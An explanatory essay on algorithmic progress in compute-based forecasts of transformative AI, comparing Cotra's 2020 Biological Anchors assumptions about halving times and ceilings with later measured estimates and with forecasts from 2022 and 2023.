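# Algorithmic progress in AI timeline forecasts: the assumptions of 2020 and what was measured later

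## How a compute-based forecast turns algorithmic progress into a date

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in training methods, architectures or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less computation. It plays a large part in forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many of these forecasts start from computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, projects how much developers will be able to buy each year, and looks for the first year in which they can buy enough. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed and bring that year forward, so the forecaster has to assume how fast algorithms will improve.

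In the best-known forecast of this kind, the Biological Anchors report of 2020, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the compute requirement halves every two to three and a half years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a halving time of about eight months in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The effect of this difference on the forecast date depends on how large the requirement is and how fast computing power grows.

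### Training compute and scaling laws

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a large body of examples. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. This count, with no adjustment for the quality of the algorithms, is the model's physical compute.

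Forecasters give it so much weight because performance improves with compute in a regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that a language model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in unfamiliar text, falls along a predictable curve as parameters, data or compute increase, provided that nothing else holds the model back. The curve is a power law:

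L = L∞ + k · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor falls in a nearly straight line. The exponent α is usually small. If it were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove only about 11% of the loss above the floor. This is why forecasters count compute in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. The slope also varies between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model. Extending the line ten OOM past the largest existing model goes well beyond what the experiments support.

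A scaling law describes one set of methods. A better architecture or cleaner data produces a new curve, on which each level of performance takes less compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Ho (2026) pictures this as a shift of the whole curve to the left, where the size of the shift is the efficiency gain.

OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported, in a note that Willison (2026) reproduced, that he could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 evaluations for about $73. The cost of reaching that score thus fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

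Only part of such a fall is algorithmic progress. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, broke down the fall in cost for an earlier replication by Karpathy, which cost $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of about ten. Better text and fewer repeated passes over it reduced the number of FLOP, accounting for a factor of about three. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of a little over two to savings that leave the number of FLOP unchanged, such as keeping the chips busier. In a compute-based forecast, only the factor of three counts as algorithmic progress, because only it lowers the FLOP requirement. This breakdown is rough, and Gundlach allows that the prices and the number of passes could each be off by a factor of four.

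### Effective compute

Better algorithms and more compute can each raise performance, so forecasters combine them in one quantity called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the algorithmic gain since a stated base year. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) interpreted it as the number of FLOP needed to reach today's capabilities by scaling up the base year's methods, with more parameters, more data and some tuning but no new ideas. They estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the physical compute of the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times as efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold.

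Physical compute is itself a product, of the dollars a developer spends and the FLOP that each dollar buys. This gives three factors in all:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in hardware performance per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

For the first two, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Multiplying these gives 5.2-fold yearly growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020. The series do not all cover the same years, so the agreement is partly luck. The hardware figure also averages over uneven growth. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the measure was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation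 of Nvidia chips.

### From a halving time to an arrival date

Researchers usually state the third factor as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed for a fixed level of performance to fall by half. A halving time of h months means a gain of a factor of 2^(12/h) a year, or about 3.61/h OOM a year.

| Halving time | Gain per year | OOM per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
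| 8 months | 2.83× | 0.45 | about 33,000× |
| 9 months | 2.52× | 0.40 | about 10,000× |
| 16 months | 1.68× | 0.23 | about 180× |
| 24 months | 1.41× | 0.15 | 32× |
| 36 months | 1.26× | 0.10 | about 10× |
| 42 months | 1.22× | 0.09 | about 7× |

The fastest and slowest rows differ by little more than a factor of two over one year, but by a factor of about 4,500 over ten. When physical compute grows 5.2-fold a year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year with a halving time of eight months, and about sevenfold with a halving time of 24 months.

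*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) explains the core of the Biological Anchors report with a graph of two lines. One line shows the FLOP needed to train transformative AI, which starts at the amount required with 2020 algorithms and falls as algorithms improve. The other shows the compute of the largest training run, which rises as hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow. The forecast date is where the lines cross and transformative AI becomes feasible.

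On a logarithmic scale, steady percentage growth is a straight line, so the crossing time takes one division. Call the distance between the two lines today the gap, in OOM. Each year the rising line closes part of it and the falling line closes another part:

years until arrival = gap in OOM ÷ (OOM per year of physical compute + OOM per year of algorithmic gain)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run today takes 10²⁴ FLOP and that transformative AI would take 10³⁶ with today's algorithms. The gap is 12 orders of magnitude (OOM), and physical compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year. If algorithmic progress adds 0.1 OOM a year (halving the compute needed every 36 months), the gap closes in 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 years. If it adds 0.3 OOM a year (halving the compute needed every 12 months), the gap closes in 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 years. The first row below repeats this case, and the other two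 change one number each.

| Gap | Physical compute, per year | Algorithms at 0.1 OOM per year | Algorithms at 0.3 OOM per year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 OOM | 0.5 OOM | 20 years | 15 years | 5 years |
| 3 OOM | 0.5 OOM | 5 years | 3.75 years | 1.25 years |
| 12 OOM | 0.1 OOM | 60 years | 30 years | 30 years |

A small change in the algorithmic rate shifts the date by that change multiplied by the gap and divided by the square of the combined rate. The same correction therefore moves a forecast by years when the gap is large but by months when it is small, and the shift is largest when physical compute grows slowly. Gaps of around 12 OOM occur in practice. Davidson's median requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while the largest training run by 2023 used about 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

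Working forecasts add detail to this basic calculation. In the interactive model that Epoch AI published in 2023, transformative AI arrives in the first year in which investment × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain exceeds the requirement. The program repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from probability distributions, and the probability of arrival by a given year is the share of simulations that have met the requirement by then. The model also limits spending on a training run to a set share of world output, and algorithmic gain levels off at a ceiling, the largest total gain the forecast allows. Once spending reaches its limit, physical compute grows only as fast as hardware improvements and world economic growth allow. The algorithmic rate then matters most, as in the table's last row, unless algorithmic gain has already reached its ceiling.

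### Algorithmic progress as a residual

A forecaster can look up budgets and chip prices, but researchers usually have to infer algorithmic efficiency. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method as taking the rise in capabilities that growth in training compute does not explain. They compare it to the Solow residual. Economists cannot observe productivity directly, so they subtract the contributions of additional capital and labour from output growth and attribute the remainder to productivity.

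When algorithmic progress is estimated by subtracting the effect of compute from the total improvement, the remainder also includes anything else that changed. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much time language models save people in consulting, data analysis and management tasks. The total effect of newer models on the logarithm of task time was 0.083, of which 0.048 came from their larger training compute. The paper attributed the remaining 0.035 to algorithmic progress, but noted that this figure also includes users learning to work with the models.

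Ho and colleagues used more than 200 language model evaluations to fit a scaling law in which loss depends on parameters, data and the calendar year, and they interpreted the effect of the year as algorithmic progress. They caution that developers scaled up their models and improved their algorithms during the same years, which makes the two contributions hard to separate. A graph in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI's research compute and the length of the tasks its models can complete rise at nearly the same slope from 2018 to 2025. The lines would look the same whether compute accounted for all of the rise in task length or half of it.

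Data are also scarce. Such an analysis needs each model's release date, training compute and score on a capability measure that stays useful for years. Developers often don't disclose training compute, and models reach the top of most benchmarks within a few years. Ho describes one comparison that gives a badly wrong estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. Together, the error bars on the more careful estimates Ho collected still range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

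*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes another problem, which more data of the same kind would not remove. Laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with the best algorithms also train on the most data, some of the gains from algorithms are attributed to data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If laboratories with better algorithms scale less because they are already ahead, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between hidden algorithmic quality and dataset size was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume, and it is hard to say even whether the correlation is positive or negative. As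 possible remedies, Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or observational data in which some outside factor changed how much compute laboratories used without changing the quality of their algorithms.

The formula also adds the two yearly rates as though each would continue without the other, which may not hold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, point out that the training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and that this growth may be responsible for much of the improvement that earlier researchers attributed to the passage of time. Some innovations save more compute the larger the training run, so their measured benefit rises with scale even if nobody invents anything new. Cunningham and colleagues sketch an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capabilities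 only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow has to lower both terms in the denominator, which delays the forecast date by more than the slowdown in compute alone would.

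## The 2020 Biological Anchors report and the image-recognition study behind it

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the year in which an AI developer could afford to train a transformative model. In an interview about the report, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would make the economy double every two and a half years instead of roughly every 25. She worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI. How much it should spend on those risks depended partly on whether a transformative model might plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years.

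Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how much computation the training might take. This gave her six hypotheses, which she weighted by plausibility.

### Six hypotheses about the training requirement

Four of the hypotheses depend on how much computation a brain performs each second. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and each fires about once a second. If one firing corresponds to one to ten FLOP, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra assumed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much. Such a model could do without some human abilities, but human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

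Three hypotheses treat the model as a very large version of the neural networks of 2020. Cotra estimated their training requirement as a product:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of data points

A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second. Cotra put the number of parameters at about 3 × 10¹⁴, and the number of data points rises almost in proportion to it. The effective horizon length is how long the model must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. A language model gets feedback after every word, while a model that plays StarCraft may get it only at the end of a ten-minute game. Learning a profession might take months of practice per data point. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and split the range into short horizons (up to about 17 minutes),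 medium (up to about 12 days) and long (up to about 32 years).

The Genome hypothesis keeps the brain-like amount of computation per second but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. A model with fewer parameters needs fewer data points, so this one would take less training compute than an ordinary network with a long horizon. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a network, because it would perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, while existing networks performed between one and 100.

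For the Lifetime hypothesis, Cotra added up the computation in one brain from birth to age 32, which comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. She then placed the median about a thousand times higher because AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for example, had trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. The Evolution hypothesis covers all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10²¹ creatures alive at a time, each with the nervous system of a small worm, over about 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives a total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

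Some of these distributions included amounts of computation that companies could already afford. AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played StarCraft, had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the Lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

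### The assumed rate and ceiling of algorithmic progress

All these requirements apply to 2020 algorithms. Cotra gave each hypothesis its own halving time and ceiling on the total gain by 2100. The last column below shows how long the gain would take to reach its ceiling if the halving time stayed constant.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Halving time | Ceiling | Years to ceiling at a constant rate |
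|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 23 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ FLOP | 3 years | 2 OOM | 20 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 3 years | 3 OOM | 30 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 3 OOM | 20 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ FLOP | 2 years | 4 OOM | 27 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2 years | 5 OOM | 33 |

The remaining 10% is the probability that the requirement is higher than any of the hypotheses predict. The average halving time with these weights is about 2.4 years, an efficiency gain of 33% a year.

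The gain follows a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then flattens as it nears its ceiling. With a ceiling of C and an initial halving time of h years, the standard form of the curve is:

gain after t years = C ÷ (1 + (C − 1) × 2^(−t/h))

With the medium-horizon values (C = 1,000 and h = 2), the gain after ten years is 31-fold, almost the same as without a ceiling. After 20 years it is about 500-fold, compared with 1,000-fold without a ceiling, and after 30 years it is 970-fold, compared with 33,000-fold.

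Filan pointed out that data from the exponential part of a logistic curve are of very little use for predicting where it will level off. Cotra agreed that the algorithmic ceilings had almost no evidence behind them and said she had "basically made up" the values. For hardware, she had a historical record to work from. Computing had improved by 12 OOM in 75 years, and she guessed that the next 80 years would bring half as much. She allowed less algorithmic improvement under the hypotheses that required less training compute. Her reasoning was that if a transformative model already takes fairly little compute to train, the algorithms are probably closer to the best they can be.

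Cotra treated breakthroughs separately from the halving times in the table, which describe only steady improvement in architectures and learning methods. A new idea might make a transformative model feasible even if none of the six hypotheses was right about 2020 algorithms, so she lowered the probability that no hypothesis is sufficient from 10% to 3% by 2100.

Filan also asked why the requirement should apply to 2020 in particular. The argument from the brain hardly depends on the state of AI, so someone could have made it in 1960 with a similar result. A forecaster who repeated it in 2050 might get the same requirement again, although 30 years of algorithmic progress should have lowered it. Cotra answered that she had compared current technology with nature, and had made the distribution wide enough that shifting it by ten years of progress would change little. How well that works depends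 on the rate of progress, since ten years is worth 1.5 OOM with a halving time of two years but 2.3 OOM with one of 16 months.

### From the requirement to a median of about 2050

Cotra projected how much computation developers could afford from 2025 onward, starting with a $1 billion training run and a price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of the report, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

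A rough calculation with the medium-horizon median shows how these assumptions lead to a date. By 2045, the price of computation has halved eight times, and spending has reached its limit, about $440 billion if the US economy grows 3% a year. A developer can then afford about 4.5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Algorithmic progress, counted from 2025, has halved the requirement ten times, from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. The required computation therefore becomes affordable around 2045, or a year or so later if we include the flattening of the logistic curve. The same arithmetic gives about 2037 for the short-horizon median and the early 2060s for the long-horizon one.

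The full model uses whole distributions, which together span about 22 orders of magnitude. It gives about an 8% probability that the computation is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She told Filan that weighting all the hypotheses equally produced a similar probability for the first 30 years, but quite different ones for the first five or ten.

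### Retraining image classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy

Cotra's main evidence for the rate of algorithmic progress was a study by Hernandez and Brown, two researchers at OpenAI. They measured how the computation needed to match AlexNet had changed over time. AlexNet is the 2012 neural network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. It labeled photographs from a large collection called ImageNet. In Hernandez and Brown's version of AlexNet, the network's top five labels included the correct one for 79.1% of test images.

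Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of later image classifiers from scratch and noted how many passes through the training images each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. To calculate the total training computation, they multiplied the FLOP the network uses per image by the 1.28 million images in one pass and by the number of passes. They covered 16 networks in all, taking the figures for EfficientNet from its developers. The trend uses only AlexNet and the five later networks that each set a new record for the least computation.

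| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in FLOP per pass | Total efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as much computation per image as AlexNet but needed eight passes instead of 90. The ShuffleNets saved mostly on computation per image. EfficientNet, the record holder in 2019, needed four passes. Its 44-fold gain means that the required computation halved about five and a half times in seven years, and Hernandez and Brown report a halving time of 16 months. Hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period.

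The 44-fold figure depends on some details of the set-up. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and the rest of its training improved this very little. Stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold, but lengthened the halving time only to about 17 months, because the halving time depends on the logarithm of the gain. The learning-rate schedule, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is, mattered more. Smoothing it often raised the measured efficiency of the later networks by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in their final accuracy. If the overall gain had been 11-fold, the halving time would have been about two years.

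Hernandez and Brown nevertheless thought their figure was probably too low. Developers had tuned the later networks for final accuracy, so further tuning to reach AlexNet's level quickly would have increased the gain. The calculation also excludes savings from less precise arithmetic. Most importantly, it starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the progress that AlexNet itself represented. They suggested that the step to a new capability could improve efficiency by a factor of 100 or more, because enlarging an older system to match it could take an enormous amount of computation.

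They also collected comparisons from other tasks:

| Earlier system | Later system | Task | Gain | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | EfficientNet | Image recognition | 10× | 4 years | 17 months |
| Seq2Seq | Transformer | Translation | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT | Transformer | Translation | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
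| OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, retrained | Dota 2, a video game | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

The ResNet-50 row tests whether the result depends on the level of accuracy. ResNet-50 had the right label among its five best guesses for 92.9% of images, and the halving time at this harder level was almost the same as at AlexNet's. The translation figures come from published figures for training compute. Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation system, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The smaller version of the Transformer, the network design that later language models adopted, matched it a fifth of the way through a training run that took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total.

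These faster rates are weaker evidence than the ImageNet trend because each comes from comparing only two systems over a short period. The Go and Dota gains each came mainly from one research group improving its own system, and part of the compute originally used for OpenAI Five went to retraining whenever the game changed. Hernandez and Brown advise against treating the game figures as rates for a whole field. The longer translation comparison is harder to dismiss because it shows a 61-fold gain over three years, more than image recognition achieved in seven.

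Even the ImageNet rate was uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) later estimated a halving time of about nine months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months.

### Integer programming and Grace's six domains

Cotra also used a result from outside AI that Hernandez and Brown cite. It concerns mixed-integer programming, a method for problems such as scheduling, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Robert Bixby, the head of a company that sells software for such problems, had collected 1,892 real examples and timed successive commercial programs on them. With hardware held fixed, the solving time halved every 13 months over 21 years, a total speedup of almost 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from hardware.

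Bixby had a commercial interest in showing fast progress. But the test stopped any program that had not found the best solution after 30,000 seconds, which made the early programs look faster than they were and the improvement look smaller. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field where measured progress was greater over the period, so the figure is better read as a high example than a typical one.

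The remaining source was *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 study by Katja Grace that included chess, Go, physics simulations and the factoring of large numbers. Grace found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much improvement as hardware. For chess and Go, the software share was the improvement that faster hardware did not explain. Grace advised readers to treat the results as optimistic, since problems with good measures probably improve faster than others.

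Cotra didn't examine Grace's study in detail, because most of it concerned methods older than deep learning and it did not report its results as reductions in the computation needed for a fixed task. She relied on a summary by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her on the report. Christiano judged Grace's findings consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. That range seems reasonable, though perhaps a little fast. If hardware doubles every two years and algorithms contribute 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware on a logarithmic scale, the halving time is 24 to 48 months.

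### Cotra's reasons for assuming slower progress

Cotra started from the 16 months from ImageNet and Christiano's range, and lengthened them to between two and three and a half years. All her values except the Lifetime one, which has a weight of only 5%, still lie within Christiano's range. Her explanation, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reproduces, begins, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main inputs. She thought the adjustment left a great deal of room for judgment and expected many readers to want to change it. In the interview with Filan, she named the computing power of the brain and the effective horizon length as the most important inputs. Algorithmic progress was probably the worst of her estimates outside the biological hypotheses.

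She made the adjustment partly because the evidence came from narrow problems with simple benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could optimise directly. Grace's caution about well-measured problems supports this reasoning, and so does the integer-programming record, since customers of commercial solvers pay for speed. The reasoning applies less well to ImageNet, where researchers competed mainly on accuracy and few were trying to reduce the computation needed to match a network from 2012. The 44-fold gain was largely a by-product of other work, and it would probably have been larger if researchers had aimed for it directly.

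Cotra also argued that nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative task, so any reduction in the compute it required would have to come through work on proxy tasks. An innovation that let image classifiers or language models train with less compute might or might not carry over to such a task. The evidence available in 2020 suggested that many innovations would. Hernandez and Brown credited the ImageNet gains mainly to five techniques, among them better-chosen network sizes and shortcut connections between layers, and considered all five relatively independent of the task. The Transformer, originally a translation system, was the basis of GPT-3 by 2020. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that the same techniques might bring only small gains on some tasks, such as certain kinds of reasoning.

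The argument from proxies is also hard to reconcile with the differences in halving times between hypotheses. Under the short-horizon hypothesis, a transformative model learns much as a language model does. Cotra reported that several researchers thought learning to predict what comes next could account for most of the training compute. If so, reducing the compute needed to train language models would lower the requirement almost directly. Yet the halving time is three years for this hypothesis and two years for the long-horizon hypothesis, which is much further from existing benchmarks. Cotra's view that hypotheses requiring less compute have less room to improve explains the order, but that is a separate argument and had little evidence behind it.

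Her remaining reason was that a transformative model might need progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. This reasoning holds when the problems advance at different speeds. If training cost is initially split equally between two skills, and the cost of one halves every year and the other every three years, the total falls 7.5-fold in six years, equivalent to halving every 25 months. By then the slower skill accounts for 94% of the remaining cost, so the total will fall only slightly faster than by half every three years.

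However, such a total always falls at least as fast as its slowest part. Of Cotra's three examples, vision had a measured halving time of 16 to 17 months, and translation, a language task, had one of four to six months. Hernandez and Brown gave no figure for motor control. A combined halving time of two years or more required some other skill to improve considerably more slowly than vision or translation. That was possible in 2020, but Cotra's sources contained no measurement of such a skill.

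Hernandez and Brown's paper offers another reason to expect slower progress. Private investment in AI start-ups had grown from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they thought this growth had probably been important in keeping up the pace. They also cited economic research on Moore's law, which found that doubling the density of chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI ideas also became harder to find, keeping the halving time constant would require ever more research effort. However, Cotra expected spending on training runs to rise several hundredfold, and research spending would probably rise too.

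Other evidence supported adjusting in the opposite direction. The ImageNet trend measures how quickly researchers reduced the compute needed for something AI could already do, whereas a transformative system would do something new. Hernandez and Brown suggested that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears. Cotra's separate allowance for breakthroughs applies only if all six hypotheses fail. If one of them is right, her model includes no period of faster progress before the first transformative system.

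Astral Codex Ten attributes Cotra's assumption of slow progress partly to the choice of AlexNet, an easy target on which researchers had already found the simple improvements. Hernandez and Brown's data give this explanation little support, at least within image recognition, because the harder ResNet-50 target produced nearly the same halving time. Halving times differed much more between tasks. If Cotra had started from the six-month halving time in the three-year translation comparison, the same proportional adjustment would have given between nine and 16 months.

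The ceilings were low compared with the gains already measured. Image classifiers had gained 1.6 OOM in seven years, and the short-horizon hypothesis allowed only 2 OOM for the rest of the century. Integer programming had gained 5.8 OOM in 21 years, more than the ceiling for any of the six hypotheses. Both records may start from less mature methods than those of 2020, which would leave less room for gains after 2020. But neither showed the levelling off that a ceiling implies, and Hernandez and Brown described the integer-programming trend as surprisingly consistent throughout.

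## Faster estimates in 2022 and 2023, and which forecasts adopted them

The nine-month halving time for image recognition comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They studied the same benchmark as Hernandez and Brown, ImageNet, but used published results for many classifiers instead of retraining networks. They fitted these results with one equation that predicts a network's accuracy from its training compute, training data and year of publication.

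### Fitting one equation to many classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu extended an existing collection of 124 models. They took at most three models from each paper and left out re-implementations of older networks, whose reported accuracy they found unreliable. Most papers don't state the training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it. They either calculated the number of operations from the network's design and the number of training passes, or multiplied the training time by the chips' speed, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their peak.

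The equation has one term for compute and one for data:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

Accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's single best guess is right. The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1, so a shortage of either compute or data keeps accuracy low. Compute and images are measured relative to AlexNet's. A later publication date has the same effect as extra compute in the first term and extra images in the second.

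Doubling the compute raises C by α_compute × ln 2, and each passing year raises it by α_year. The halving time is the number of years that have the same effect as one doubling:

halving time in years = ln 2 × α_compute ÷ α_year

The fitted values are 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year, which give a halving time of about eight months. To measure the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamples of their dataset. The average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months, or from a tenfold gain a year down to 1.4-fold. The interval contains Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and the two years that Cotra assumed for her medium-horizon, long-horizon and Evolution hypotheses, but not the three years or more that she assumed for the others.

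The effect of the year on the data term was close to zero, so the innovations seem to have reduced the need for compute rather than for images. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to the improvement from one network to another. The result depends on which factor one changes first, so they averaged over every possible order. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, algorithms accounted for 65% of the improvement and compute for the rest. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, two later networks, algorithms accounted for only 25%, compute for 50% and data for 25%. The smaller share for algorithms doesn't show that algorithmic progress slowed down, because the equation assumes a constant yearly gain. Erdil and Besiroglu had too little good data to tell whether the pace had changed.

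The small dataset also meant that quite different sets of parameters fitted the results about equally well, and in 2% to 5% of the redrawn datasets the fit jumped from one set to another. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add assumptions about plausible parameter values to keep the estimates reasonable.

### Why the same benchmark gave nine months and 16 months

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest two reasons for the difference. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Older designs can reach it with more compute alone, which makes better algorithms look less important. In their fitted model, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and less than a month for 88%. Top networks had reached about 87% without extra training data.

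However, at AlexNet's accuracy, which is about 63% on this measure, their model still gives a halving time of seven to eight months, about half of what Hernandez and Brown measured. When Hernandez and Brown tested a harder target, ResNet-50's accuracy, they got 17 months. The choice of target therefore explains little of the difference unless the target accuracy is very high.

Their other reason is that programming libraries improved. Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software, which may have helped those networks too and made later progress look smaller. But a faster library mostly lets a chip perform the same operations in less time, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations. Better libraries are more likely to have affected Erdil and Besiroglu's own figures. In some cases they estimated FLOP from training time, assuming that chips ran at a fixed 30% of peak speed.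 A faster library would then shorten the training and make the network appear to have needed fewer FLOP. A forecaster who also assumes that developers will use their chips more efficiently would count the same gain twice.

Scale may explain more of the difference, since Erdil and Besiroglu point out that some designs work well only in large training runs. Karpathy, for example, found that a tiny Vision Transformer did badly when limited to the compute of a 1989 network. Published results include large networks trained at the scale that suits them, while retraining to AlexNet's modest accuracy could miss part of their advantage. There may also be little difference to explain, since 16 months lies well within the interval.

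### The rates that four forecasts used

None of the four forecasts from these years used the nine-month figure unchanged. The table compares them with Cotra's original assumptions.

| Forecast | Halving time | Gain per year | Limit on the total gain | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.22× to 1.41× | 2 to 5 OOM | 2052 |
| Hobbhahn, 2022 | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1.54× to 1.70× | Not among the main changes | 2036 |
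| Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs, 2022 | 1.6 years | 1.54× | As in Cotra's model | About 2090 |
| Davidson, 2023 | 2.8 years, later 2.2 | 1.28×, later 1.37× | Diminishing returns to research | 2045 |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach, 2023 | About 1.1 years | About 1.8× | Uncertain, median 5.2 OOM | 2029 |

Davidson's rates are for the period before AI systems contribute to research, and the Direct Approach row uses median values. The dates are not strictly comparable, because Davidson's is for AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks and the others are for transformative AI.

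### Cotra's model with new inputs

The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn revised Biological Anchors in 2022 and shortened the halving time to between 1.3 and 1.6 years (16 to 19 months), roughly the ImageNet rate without Cotra's adjustment. Hobbhahn thought that Transformers were improving faster than image classifiers and that the usual measurements left out gains from specialised chips, compilers and programming libraries. He also expected AI to speed up AI research, for instance by finding faster ways to multiply matrices.

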